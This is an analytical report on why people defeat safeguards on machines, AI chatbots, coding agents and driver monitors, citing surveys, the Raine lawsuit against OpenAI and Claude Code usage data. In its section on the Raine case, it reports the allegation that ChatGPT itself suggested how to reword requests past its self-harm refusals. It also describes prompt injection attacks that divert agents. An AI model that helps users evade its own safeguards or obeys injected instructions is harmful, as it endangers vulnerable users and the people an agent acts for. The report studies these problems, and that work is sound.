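# When users defeat an AI system's safeguards: who is responsible and what follows

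## What does it mean to defeat a safeguard?

A safeguard is any feature of a machine or computer system meant to prevent harm. Examples include the cage around a robot arm, a chatbot's refusals, and the prompts with which an AI agent asks permission before it deletes files. To defeat a safeguard is to make it ineffective on purpose and keep using the system. People often do this. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a guidance page from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), cites occupational safety experts' estimate that somebody has tampered with the safeguards on a quarter of all machines, temporarily or permanently, and links the practice to thousands of work accidents a year. When an injury follows, the maker can blame the user, the user can blame a badly designed safeguard, and an employer may also be involved. The same dispute arises with AI systems, whose safeguards often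 work less predictably than a switch on a machine door.

Four cases show the range. The first three are typical situations and the last is a real one.

A machinist has to set up a machine that will not run while its guard is open. She can't see the work properly with the guard closed, so she disables the switch that detects the guard and does the job with the guard open.

A programmer works with an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on his computer. The agent keeps stopping to ask for his approval, and after a few dozen interruptions he turns the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips these prompts.

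A driver owns a car that steers itself on the motorway as long as the driver supervises. A monitor checks for signs of attention and sounds a warning when they are missing. The driver finds the warnings tiresome and gets the monitor to register attention even when the driver isn't paying any.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to confide in it, according to PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed him towards help more than 100 times. According to The Decoder, the company also argues that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

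### How an interlock works

The switch in the machinist's case is part of an interlock. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current international standard for these devices, defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is not closed.

In a typical interlock, the guard carries an actuator, such as a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag. When the guard closes, a position switch detects the actuator and signals the control system, which then permits the machine to start. If somebody opens the guard while the machine is running, the actuator moves away, the signal changes and the control system issues a stop command. If a machine takes time to stop, the designer can add a lock that holds the guard shut until the danger has passed.

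The switch detects only the actuator, not whether the guard is in place or whose hand is near the blade. If someone uses a substitute actuator, as in a photograph that DGUV uses to illustrate the problem, the machine runs as though the guard were shut. Many other safeguards have the same weakness because they respond to a sign of safety rather than to safety itself. A driver monitor, for example, measures something like gaze or hands on the wheel, and its designers infer attention from that.

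### The safeguards on AI systems

AI systems have few physical guards. Their main safeguards are of six kinds:

- Refusals trained into the model. During training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests or to answer them in a safer way. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who show signs of wanting to hurt themselves towards help, Tuquero reports. The refusal is not a separate part that someone could unscrew. It comes from the same network that answers every other question, and it can vary with the wording and the course of a conversation.
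- Separate filters. A second program inspects what goes into the model, what comes out, or what the model is about to do. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes each proposed action through such a filter, which aims to block anything destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.
- Permission prompts. The agent stops before an action and waits for a person to approve it.
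- Attention monitors. These check that the human supervisor of a partly automated system is still supervising.
- Age checks. Some ask for proof of age and others estimate it. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, assesses users' information and activity to find those under 18, whom it barred from direct conversation with its chatbots in November 2025.
- Account bans. A developer closes the account of someone who has broken its rules, so that this safeguard acts on the person and not on any single request.

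Safeguards also differ in whom they protect. The interlock mainly protects the machinist, while a permission prompt protects the programmer's files and perhaps his employer's customers. The driver's monitor protects the driver and everyone else on the road. A refusal may protect the person asking, as it should have protected Raine, or a stranger whom that person wants to harm. A user who defeats a safeguard may therefore be risking his own safety or someone else's.

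### What counts as defeat

ISO defines defeating an interlock as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses the device, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. A person must be able to do this by hand or with "readily available objects", which include everyday items, tools needed for the machine's normal use, and spare keys that nobody has kept under control. The definition is written for designers, who have to expect this kind of tampering. A separate chapter covers how to reduce the motive for it.

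A broader definition works better for safeguards in general. A person defeats a safeguard by deliberately making it ineffective while continuing to use the system. A machinist who cuts the power to a machine and walks away has not defeated its safeguards, because the machine is no longer in use. The definition applies regardless of how much skill the act took or whether a designer could have foreseen it, though these may affect who is to blame.

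Five other things resemble defeat, and each of the four cases lies close to at least one of them.

Inattention is similar to defeating a safeguard, but distinct from it. A driver who looks at a phone while the monitor is working is inattentive, and the monitor is there to catch this. A driver who feeds the monitor false signs of attention has defeated it. The programmer's case is harder to classify, because a permission prompt can nearly stop working without anyone intending it. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers had not set out to disable anything, but they blocked only about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

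Ordinary misuse means using a system for a forbidden or unintended purpose while its safeguards stay in place. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so a user who asks a forbidden question and gets a refusal has misused the product without defeating a safeguard. OpenAI's court filing does not separate misuse from defeat. It attributes the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, as quoted by Futurism. Only the narrower claim, that he reworded requests to get past refusals, describes defeating a safeguard.

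Even that claim is not simple. A New York Times account held in the AI Incident Database traces the idea for the rewording to ChatGPT itself. If this is right, the product supplied both the safeguard and the way around it. Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule of outright refusal on self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it took the subject off its list of disallowed content. On their account, OpenAI had removed much of the safeguard before Adam tested it. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the press that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI replies in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and it has given the court the transcripts. The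 company has separately acknowledged that some of its safeguards degrade over long interactions, which is a failure of the safeguard rather than a defeat of it by a user. No court had settled the matter by August 2026, when a San Francisco judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the coordinated cases against the company, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

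An authorised override is a means, provided by the designer, for permitted users to suspend a safeguard. For example, ISO sets requirements for escape, auxiliary and emergency releases on locked machine guards. Claude Code has a setting that disables every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that setting as "unsafe in most situations". By the definition above, a programmer who uses it has not defeated a safeguard, because Anthropic permits its use despite the warning.

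Permission has more than one source, however. A firm may forbid its staff to use an override that Anthropic supplies, and an employee who uses it then has Anthropic's permission but breaks the firm's rules. Users can also apply a permitted override so broadly that no safeguard remains. Claude Code lets them write rules that approve certain commands in advance. About 5% of active users of its command-line version have a rule that approves every command, and another 43% have rules that do nearly the same in practice. These users all used the feature as offered, but when auto mode is on, Anthropic sets these very broad rules aside because they would let commands skip the filter. Anthropic evidently did not mean to authorise every use of its own override.

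Modification changes the product itself. A machinist who rebuilds the control circuit has modified the machine, and so, in a sense, has a company that retrains a downloaded model for its own purposes. The company may weaken the model's refusals without intending to, in which case it has modified the model but not defeated a safeguard. A user who gets past a refusal by rewording a question has defeated a safeguard without changing the product. Product law determines whether a change is large enough to shift legal responsibility.

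In the last of the five cases, someone else attacks the system without the user's knowledge. AI agents read web pages, files and messages, and an attacker can plant instructions there that divert the agent from what its user asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is then a victim, but may still have made the attack easier, as a test by the firm Trajectory Labs suggests. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions, and 19.03% when the agent had full access. Against Anthropic's newest models, no attacks succeeded under auto mode, and 0.09% did with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so readers should compare the companies with some caution. The results for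 GPT-5.6 Sol still show that a user's choice to drop a safeguard and a stranger's attack can together cause an accident.

### The parties, and what it means to be responsible

Up to five parties matter when harm follows. The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer makes it available in an organisation or a product. The employer directs the person who uses it, the user operates it, and a bystander may be harmed without having had any say. One party can have several of these roles. The programmer's firm is probably both deployer and employer. In the Raine case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, there was no employer, and the user was the person who died. The list leaves out the AI system itself. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also excludes it, on the grounds that no legal system treats AI as a legal person and that AI cannot choose to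 act otherwise than it does.

The word "responsible" also has several meanings. Porter and colleagues distinguish four, which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal responsibility, and the responsibility that comes with a role. After an accident, these concern, respectively, who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who owes compensation, and who has a duty to prevent it from happening again. Legal responsibility also covers criminal punishment, and role responsibility also covers duties that existed before the accident.

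Porter and colleagues propose that an act is a cause of harm if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. It need not be the only cause or the most important one, so many parties can cause the same harm. To be to blame, a person must also have been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of the care that people owe one another.

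Suppose the machinist's unguarded machine throws out a piece of metal and injures a visitor. She helped cause the injury by disabling the switch. The manufacturer's design may also have been a cause, if she would have left the switch alone with a guard that let her see the work. She deserves blame if she knew the danger and had a real choice, but less if a supervisor pressed her to keep up the pace. Her employer may have to pay the compensation, because the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can bear this vicarious liability without having contributed to the harm at all. The duty to prevent a recurrence rests largely with the manufacturer and the employer, and the machinist can do nothing more about that machine if she is dismissed. DGUV holds that companies that make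 machines and companies that operate them both have a legal duty to ensure safety, and that nobody should run a machine whose design gives people a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards.

A fatal accident shows how unevenly these responsibilities can fall. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, had been negligent. Porter and colleagues do not dispute this, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures, which contributed to the death and which she could not have corrected. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, so only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable.

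## Why do workers defeat the safeguards on machines?

Workers mostly defeat machine safeguards to finish a job faster or to see what they are doing, and often a manager knows about it. Most of the evidence comes from two German surveys, a small British study, and a Canadian project that compiled 72 benefits or circumstances that encourage workers to defeat safeguards. The same research suggests that bad design only partly explains the behavior, because many workers also underestimate the danger and leave a safeguard disabled after finishing the job they disabled it for.

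### How common it is

Between 2020 and 2022 the German accident insurers surveyed 839 people, nearly 70% of them occupational safety professionals, about the companies they worked for or supervised. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), respondents estimated on average that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily for a particular task on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because it also exposes people who don't know about it. The overall estimate ranged from 22.4% of machines in the chemical sector to 39.6% in wood and metal processing.

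Asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of the survey's respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% setup and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. Each of these jobs usually requires a worker to watch the machine move or control its movements precisely, and a guard designed for normal production can make that impossible. Some machines have a special mode for such work, such as running slowly with the guard open. If there is no such mode, or it doesn't suit the job, the worker has an incentive to defeat the safeguard.

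Over a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had also known a manufacturer's own staff to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Several reported that the fitters had explained how to defeat them, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator for its interlock.

An earlier German study reported a figure that looks higher. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety professionals. These respondents estimated that almost 37% of safeguards in metalworking companies were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a short English account of the project, divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily.

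The 37% and 27% figures don't show whether the problem shrank, because the older one is a share of safeguards and the newer one a share of machines. If a machine has four guards and somebody defeats one, the whole machine counts as defeated but only a quarter of its safeguards do. So 37% of safeguards could correspond to an even larger share of machines. The older study also covered only metalworking, and the closest recent figure is 39.6% of machines in wood and metal processing. Most of the recent respondents (57.3%) did think defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

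All these figures are survey respondents' estimates. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. DGUV recruited its respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media, which probably attracted people with an interest in the subject. Safety staff may also miss defeats that workers reverse before an inspection. In the 2006 study, companies' own safety professionals estimated that just under a third of safeguards were defeated, a lower figure than the other respondents gave. The surveys are good evidence that defeat is common, but differences of a few percentage points between them mean little.

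### Does tolerance by managers cause it?

In the recent survey, 50.7% of respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company, and only 16.9% answered with a clear no. DGUV then compared companies whose managers tolerate defeating safeguards in at least some circumstances with companies whose managers do not.

| | Managers tolerate defeat | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
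| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV sees these differences as a sign of managers' "huge influence" on safety. That may be right, but a correlation within one questionnaire can't establish it.

Frequent defeat and accidents could be the reason a company was classed as tolerant, even if its managers' attitude had no effect on either. DGUV appears to have classed companies as tolerant based on the question about whether a superior knew. A manager is more likely to come across a defeated safeguard in a factory that has many of them, and an accident will usually bring one to light.

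Badly designed machines or tight deadlines could also explain why defeated safeguards and tolerant managers occur together, since they give workers a reason to defeat safeguards and managers a reason to tolerate it. Company size could contribute too. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, respondents estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 23.1% in large companies, and managers in small companies were also more likely to know. But size probably doesn't explain much of the higher rate in tolerant companies. If defeat depended on size alone, the published percentages imply that tolerant companies would average about 28% of machines, barely above the overall average and well below the 33% reported. Industry could matter more, but DGUV gives no similar breakdown of tolerance by industry.

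A third difficulty is that the same person answered every question. A safety officer who thinks poorly of the company may give a high estimate of defeated safeguards, remember more accidents and judge the managers harshly. The survey also asked whether an accident had ever happened, so its figures are not accident rates and depend partly on how many machines a company has and how long the respondent has known it. To measure the effect of tolerance, researchers would need to count defeated safeguards before and after some companies changed their policy, and make the same counts at similar companies that did not.

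More direct evidence suggests that managers and colleagues play a part. For the 2006 study, inspectors also completed a detailed questionnaire, with the operator if possible, on each of 202 machines where they had found a defeated safeguard or staff had pointed one out. In 14% of cases the operator was expected to defeat the safeguard, and in 10% there was strong pressure from colleagues. In 83% of cases the operators thought that the company benefited. These answers may be self-serving, but they show how tolerance could work, by removing the fear of a reprimand and sometimes making defeat part of the job. They also suggest that tolerance is rarely the whole cause, since a worker still needs some reason to disable the safeguard.

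### The reasons workers give

The operators in the 2006 study mostly gave practical reasons. About a quarter said that defeating the safeguards let them work faster or produce more, and a similar share said it gave them a better view of the process. Over 9% said they could not do the work otherwise. More than half of the machines were at most ten years old, so old equipment was not the main problem.

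The study gives conflicting figures for how many of the machines lacked a safe way to do the job. Its overview puts the share at about 30 to 40%. Its technical chapter puts it at 60 of the 100 machines whose safeguards were defeated for automatic operation, and 63 of the 82 whose safeguards were defeated for other work such as setup. On either count, many workers had no safe alternative, and a substantial number had one but defeated the safeguard anyway.

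British researchers heard similar complaints about computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to a program. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, which the British safety regulator commissioned from its own laboratory, lists four activities commonly associated with defeat: setting up, testing new programs, clearing away metal chips and removing rough edges. Both managers and operators regarded defeating interlocks as normal. HSE warns that the sample was small and may not represent the industry.

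*How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* (Procter), written by the director of a company that makes machine guards, describes the findings in more detail. Operators complained that they couldn't see well through the guards and that flying chips soon marked the clear panels. Some workpieces were too large or awkward for the guard to close around them. Experienced operators generally knew the hazards, but believed they could work safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. Some interviewees thought that guards and interlocks existed more to let designers claim compliance with safety standards than to protect workers.

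The British researchers used a model of behaviour called PRECEDE to sort the influences on operators into three groups. Predisposing influences are what a person brings to the job, such as training and experience. Enabling influences make the behaviour possible or useful, such as an impractical guard or a poor view. Reinforcing influences are consequences that encourage or discourage a repeat, such as discipline or a manager who ignores the practice. A machinist with twenty years of experience might trust her own skill and open a guard because she can't see through it. If she then finishes early and her supervisor doesn't object, she is more likely to do it again. On this account, a better window would fix the poor view but wouldn't change her confidence or her supervisor's tolerance of the practice.

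### The list of 72 incentives

The fullest list of such influences comes from a research group in Quebec. Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, draws 72 incentives from earlier publications and sorts them into five categories:

- Ergonomics (14 incentives), such as a guard that blocks the view or the light.
- Productivity (17), such as time pressure, or the lack of an operating mode for adjustments.
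- Behaviour (12), such as habit, or experienced operators' belief that they are at less risk than others.
- Machine or safeguarding (17), such as false alarms, or a safeguard that is easy to disable.
- Corporate climate (12), such as poor training, missing supervision, or managers who order or ignore defeat.

Haghighi takes the relatively small number of behavioural incentives as a sign that researchers don't attribute the defeat of safeguards to operators alone. But the number of incentives in a category is a poor measure of its importance, because the count rises whenever researchers divide a motive more finely. Four of the productivity incentives, for example, are close variants of the complaint that safeguards take up time.

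Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah turned the list into a spreadsheet for safety staff. The user enters a task and the safeguard that applies to it, and records whether anyone is bypassing that safeguard. The user then marks each of the 72 incentives as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect. The spreadsheet returns one of four levels for the "probability of bypassing":

- High, if someone is bypassing the safeguard and at least half of the incentives present have a significant effect.
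- Significant, if someone is bypassing it and fewer than half do.
- Moderate, if nobody is bypassing it but at least one incentive is present.
- Low, if there is no reasonably foreseeable incentive.

Haghighi tested the method on accident reports, including one about a death at a textile factory. An automated knitting machine was not gathering its fabric correctly. The operator should have shut it off before reaching in, but instead bypassed the interlocks on the guards so the machine kept running with the guards open. The moving parts crushed the operator. Haghighi identified ten incentives from the report.

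| Incentive | Category | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate training about defeat | Corporate climate | Significant |
| Inadequate policies and procedures | Corporate climate | Significant |
| Managers order, tolerate or ignore defeat | Corporate climate | Significant |
| Defeat is a habit | Behaviour | Significant |
| The safeguard is easy to disable | Machine or safeguarding | Significant |
| Switches or software are easy to reach | Machine or safeguarding | Significant |
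| Defeat is not part of the safety culture's concerns | Corporate climate | Slight |
| No supervision of whether safeguards are working | Corporate climate | Slight |
| No discipline for defeat | Corporate climate | Slight |
| The task requires removing the safeguard | Productivity | Slight |

Six of the ten, more than half, have a significant effect, and the operator had bypassed the safeguard, so the level is High.

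The example also shows weaknesses in the method. The two upper levels apply only where someone is already bypassing the safeguard, so they don't predict whether anyone will start. Under the rule about half of the incentives, three more incentives with a slight effect would have made the factory's score six out of thirteen and lowered the level to Significant, although the workers would have had more reasons to defeat the guard. The marks also partly reflect the quality of the evidence. Haghighi rated the lack of supervision and discipline as slight because the accident investigators mentioned them only in their recommendations. The list is probably more useful for finding incentives than for estimating a probability.

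*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) reports a trial at four companies in Quebec, where five safety practitioners assessed 37 tasks on 18 machines. They recorded 20 combinations of task and safeguard in which people were bypassing the safeguard. The incentives included convenience in 18 of these, the need to remove the safeguard to do the task in 17, habit in 11, ease of disabling the safeguard in 11, and underestimated risk in nine.

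This supports the view that badly fitting safeguards are the most common problem, though the support is weaker than it looks from the totals. At one company, a single practitioner entered the same two incentives, convenience and the need to remove the safeguard, for six tasks, and those entries make up about a third of the total for each incentive. Practitioners may also notice an awkward guard more easily than a worker's habit.

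### Nurses and barcode scanners

Workers outside factories also get round safeguards that don't fit their work. In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving a drug, and the system warns them if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode checks on medication at five American hospitals. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and analysed records of overridden alerts, and identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications they charted.

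Many of the causes were mundane, such as smudged, torn or missing barcodes, soaked or chewed wristbands, drained scanner batteries and failed wireless connections. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes away from the patients, for instance on a cart. Scanning a copy didn't confirm that the right patient was about to receive the drug, just as a substitute actuator doesn't show that a guard is shut.

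The percentages do not measure how often nurses defeated the check, let alone how often they made a mistake. The system provided the override, and a nurse whose patient urgently needs a drug may be right to use it when a wristband won't scan. But the study shows that the incentives also exist outside metalworking and affect people who do not dislike safety rules. In nursing, however, the risk falls mainly on the patient, who may not know about the workaround.

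### Is it a rational response to bad design?

Procter argues that guards should protect people without hindering production, so that nobody needs to defeat them. This is reasonable, though Procter sells guards and so has a commercial interest in the argument. If it is right, defeat is mostly a rational response to safeguards that don't fit the work. The jobs during which people defeat safeguards, the reasons operators give and the lack of safe operating modes all support that view. Few workers seem to do it for excitement, as only 3% of operators in the 2006 study regarded defeat as a sporting challenge.

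But a rational decision also requires a reasonable idea of the risk, and the evidence that operators had one is weaker. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety professionals rated it at 4.23. Over 58% of operators thought the danger was low or very low, compared with 17% of the experts. Apfeld and colleagues treat the experts' judgement as close to the truth, which is debatable, since inspectors may be inclined to see danger. But there had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, and although not all of them were due to defeat, they hardly suggest that the danger was low.

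Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience. Each time a worker defeats a safeguard and nothing happens, the act seems safer, until she stops thinking of it as a risk. This experience is misleading. Suppose that working with a defeated guard carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury per shift, and that a machinist works 220 shifts a year. She has about a 98% chance of avoiding serious injury in any one year, so her experience will probably reassure her for a long time. But if she keeps working this way for 40 years, her chance of at least one serious injury is about 59%.

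Habit also seems to matter. When workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular kind of work, they did not restore it for automatic operation in 69% of cases, although about 90% of the defeats were quick to reverse. Someone who will need the guard open again in an hour may reasonably see no point in restoring it, but this leaves people exposed to the danger when the original reason for the defeat no longer applies. Some of the stated reasons are doubtful. Operators of machining centres (enclosed, computer-controlled machines) often complained that the guard blocked their view. The study's technical experts replied that opening the door didn't help, since coolant and flying chips hid the workpiece anyway. Apfeld and colleagues add that higher productivity can serve as an excuse.

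The effect of ease is harder to assess. Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases it needed no special tool or other material. Manufacturers of interlock switches privately admitted that they sold considerably more actuators than switches, although each switch needs only one. In DGUV's recent survey, 45.4% of respondents reported frequent or permanent defeat of movable guards, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers. But light barriers are both harder to defeat and less of a hindrance, so this comparison can't show which of the two explains the difference. Difficulty alone does not seem to prevent defeat. Fixed guards are usually held on by several screws that are hard to reach, yet 32.1% of respondents reported that they were frequently or permanently defeated.

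A poor fit between the safeguard and the job is therefore a good explanation of why workers first defeat a safeguard, especially where the machine has no safe mode for the job, but a weaker explanation of why they keep doing it. By then many of them no longer see much danger, they already have the means to do it, and the supervisor has often known for some time.

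## Why do people get round the safeguards of AI systems?

Many people get round the safeguards of AI systems because the safeguards get in the way of their work, which is also why machinists open the guards on their machines. Others are curious, some want what the safeguard is meant to keep from them, and some want to harm somebody else. Separating these four kinds of user is useful because a change that removes one motive may not affect another.

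- A hurried user wants to finish a task, and the safeguard costs time. The programmer who turns off his agent's permission prompts is an example.
- A curious user wants to find out where the limits are, or enjoys testing them.
- A vulnerable user is in distress, or too young to judge the risk, and the safeguard is there for that user's own protection.
- A malicious user means to harm someone else.

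These labels describe a motive on one occasion, and people can move between them. Someone who tests a chatbot for fun may later return to it in distress. Hurried users are the easiest to study because they often admit what they did and the software may record it, whereas few people will say in a survey that they meant harm.

### Programmers who stop reading the prompts

Some of the best data on hurried users come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can count what programmers do instead of asking them. The company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of sessions start with the prompts off. It also reports that 62% of users have either turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" when the agent wanted to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written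 their own rule to approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Nearly all of these people had written a very broad rule that approves almost any command. A programmer who only wanted to avoid pointless prompts could write a narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies code. Anthropic says many users choose broad rules for convenience, which is plausible because one broad rule saves dozens of small decisions.

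Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. The 62% combines people who turned off every check with people who may have silenced a single prompt once. The 25% doesn't separate dangerous sessions from those where a programmer skips the prompts on an isolated machine, which carries little risk because the agent can't reach anything valuable.

Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. An agent asks for permission, the programmer reads the command, and the command turns out to be harmless. After this has happened a few hundred times, reading seems like a waste of effort and clicking "approve" becomes a habit. When a dangerous command appears in the same kind of box, the programmer approves it too.

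A programmer's habit of approving prompts without reading them properly is easy to understand. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. He would then have to read for almost three hours to catch one dangerous command. That is worth doing if the command would delete a customer database, but not if it would only overwrite a scratch file. He can't tell which it is until he has read the prompt, and nearly all the prompts he has seen didn't matter.

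Unlike a machinist who disables a switch, a programmer who approves commands by reflex may never have decided to do without the safeguard. In that case he has not defeated it, even though he has made it almost useless. Any record of the session will show that he approved the command that did the damage, which may look worse for him than if he had turned the prompts off.

If at least 97% of commands are harmless and useful, a careful reader would approve about as many, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore compares this rate with how users respond to plans, which they reject 39% of the time when Claude presents them for approval. This suggests that users read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they have a better idea rather than because they see a danger. Reading a plan also helps programmers get the result they want,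 whereas they gain nothing from reading most permission prompts. Anthropic published these figures when it announced a replacement for most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts fail. The test in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

### Employees who use unapproved tools

Office workers often get round a different safeguard, their employer's control over which AI tools they use. Employers approve tools partly to control where confidential data goes. An employee who pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account avoids the employer's protections without tampering with the approved tool.

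The practice seems to be common. In a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 70% of employees who used AI at work said they used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer. The researchers write in Startup Daily that 48% had uploaded sensitive company or customer information to public AI tools and 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 63% had seen colleagues use AI inappropriately.

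Only two in five employees in that survey said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know. So more people admitted to breaking a policy than knew of one on generative AI. They may have been thinking of broader rules, such as a duty to keep customer data confidential. But the figures also suggest that many employees are guessing what their employer allows.

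People get round AI safeguards for reasons similar to those of factory workers. TechIntelPro reports a survey of 2,000 British and American employees in which 60% were willing to accept the security risks of unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, described in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that even approved tools often don't do what staff need. Those employees are much like a machinist whose machine has no safe mode for setup.

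Managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI tools. In a Cybernews survey of 1,003 American workers in August 2025, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, and 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools themselves, and people who break the rules they set can hardly enforce them with much conviction.

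In another survey, described in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, a third of those who used AI said they would avoid telling their managers. At organisations with at least 1,500 people, 72% admitted using AI even though they believed it was prohibited. The two surveys are compatible, because an unapproved tool isn't necessarily a forbidden one. A manager may tolerate a tool that nobody in the company has considered, while an employee who knows of a ban has a reason to keep quiet.

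Estimates of how many people do this vary widely. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations, which put the share who use AI outside the IT department's control at between a fifth and a third. Fortune (2025) reports an MIT study in which employees of over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% had bought official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, so it can be high even if only a minority of staff at each one do it. The survey results also depend on what people are willing to say and how they understand "approved". Like the German estimates for machines, they are better evidence that the practice is widespread than of its exact extent.

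### Drivers who learn the timing of the warnings

Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). Most research on how drivers get round these systems concerns cars that can steer themselves under supervision, because those cars make it easiest to stop paying attention.

Few drivers admit to tricking a system that monitors their attention. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 American owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Most had received a reminder to pay attention, usually while they were doing something besides driving, which could include talking to a passenger. Of the drivers who were doing something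 else, 2% of Super Cruise users and 6% of users of each of the other systems said they had stopped the reminders so that they could carry on. That is fewer than 20 people. Others may have done so without admitting it, but most owners didn't seem to resent the reminders. More than half called them extremely helpful, and only about a fifth of those who had received one found it at least somewhat annoying.

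In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of a month of driving by 14 people who had never used partial automation and were each lent a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder and then added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

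Drivers in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and MIT learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). They drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the reminders, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards.

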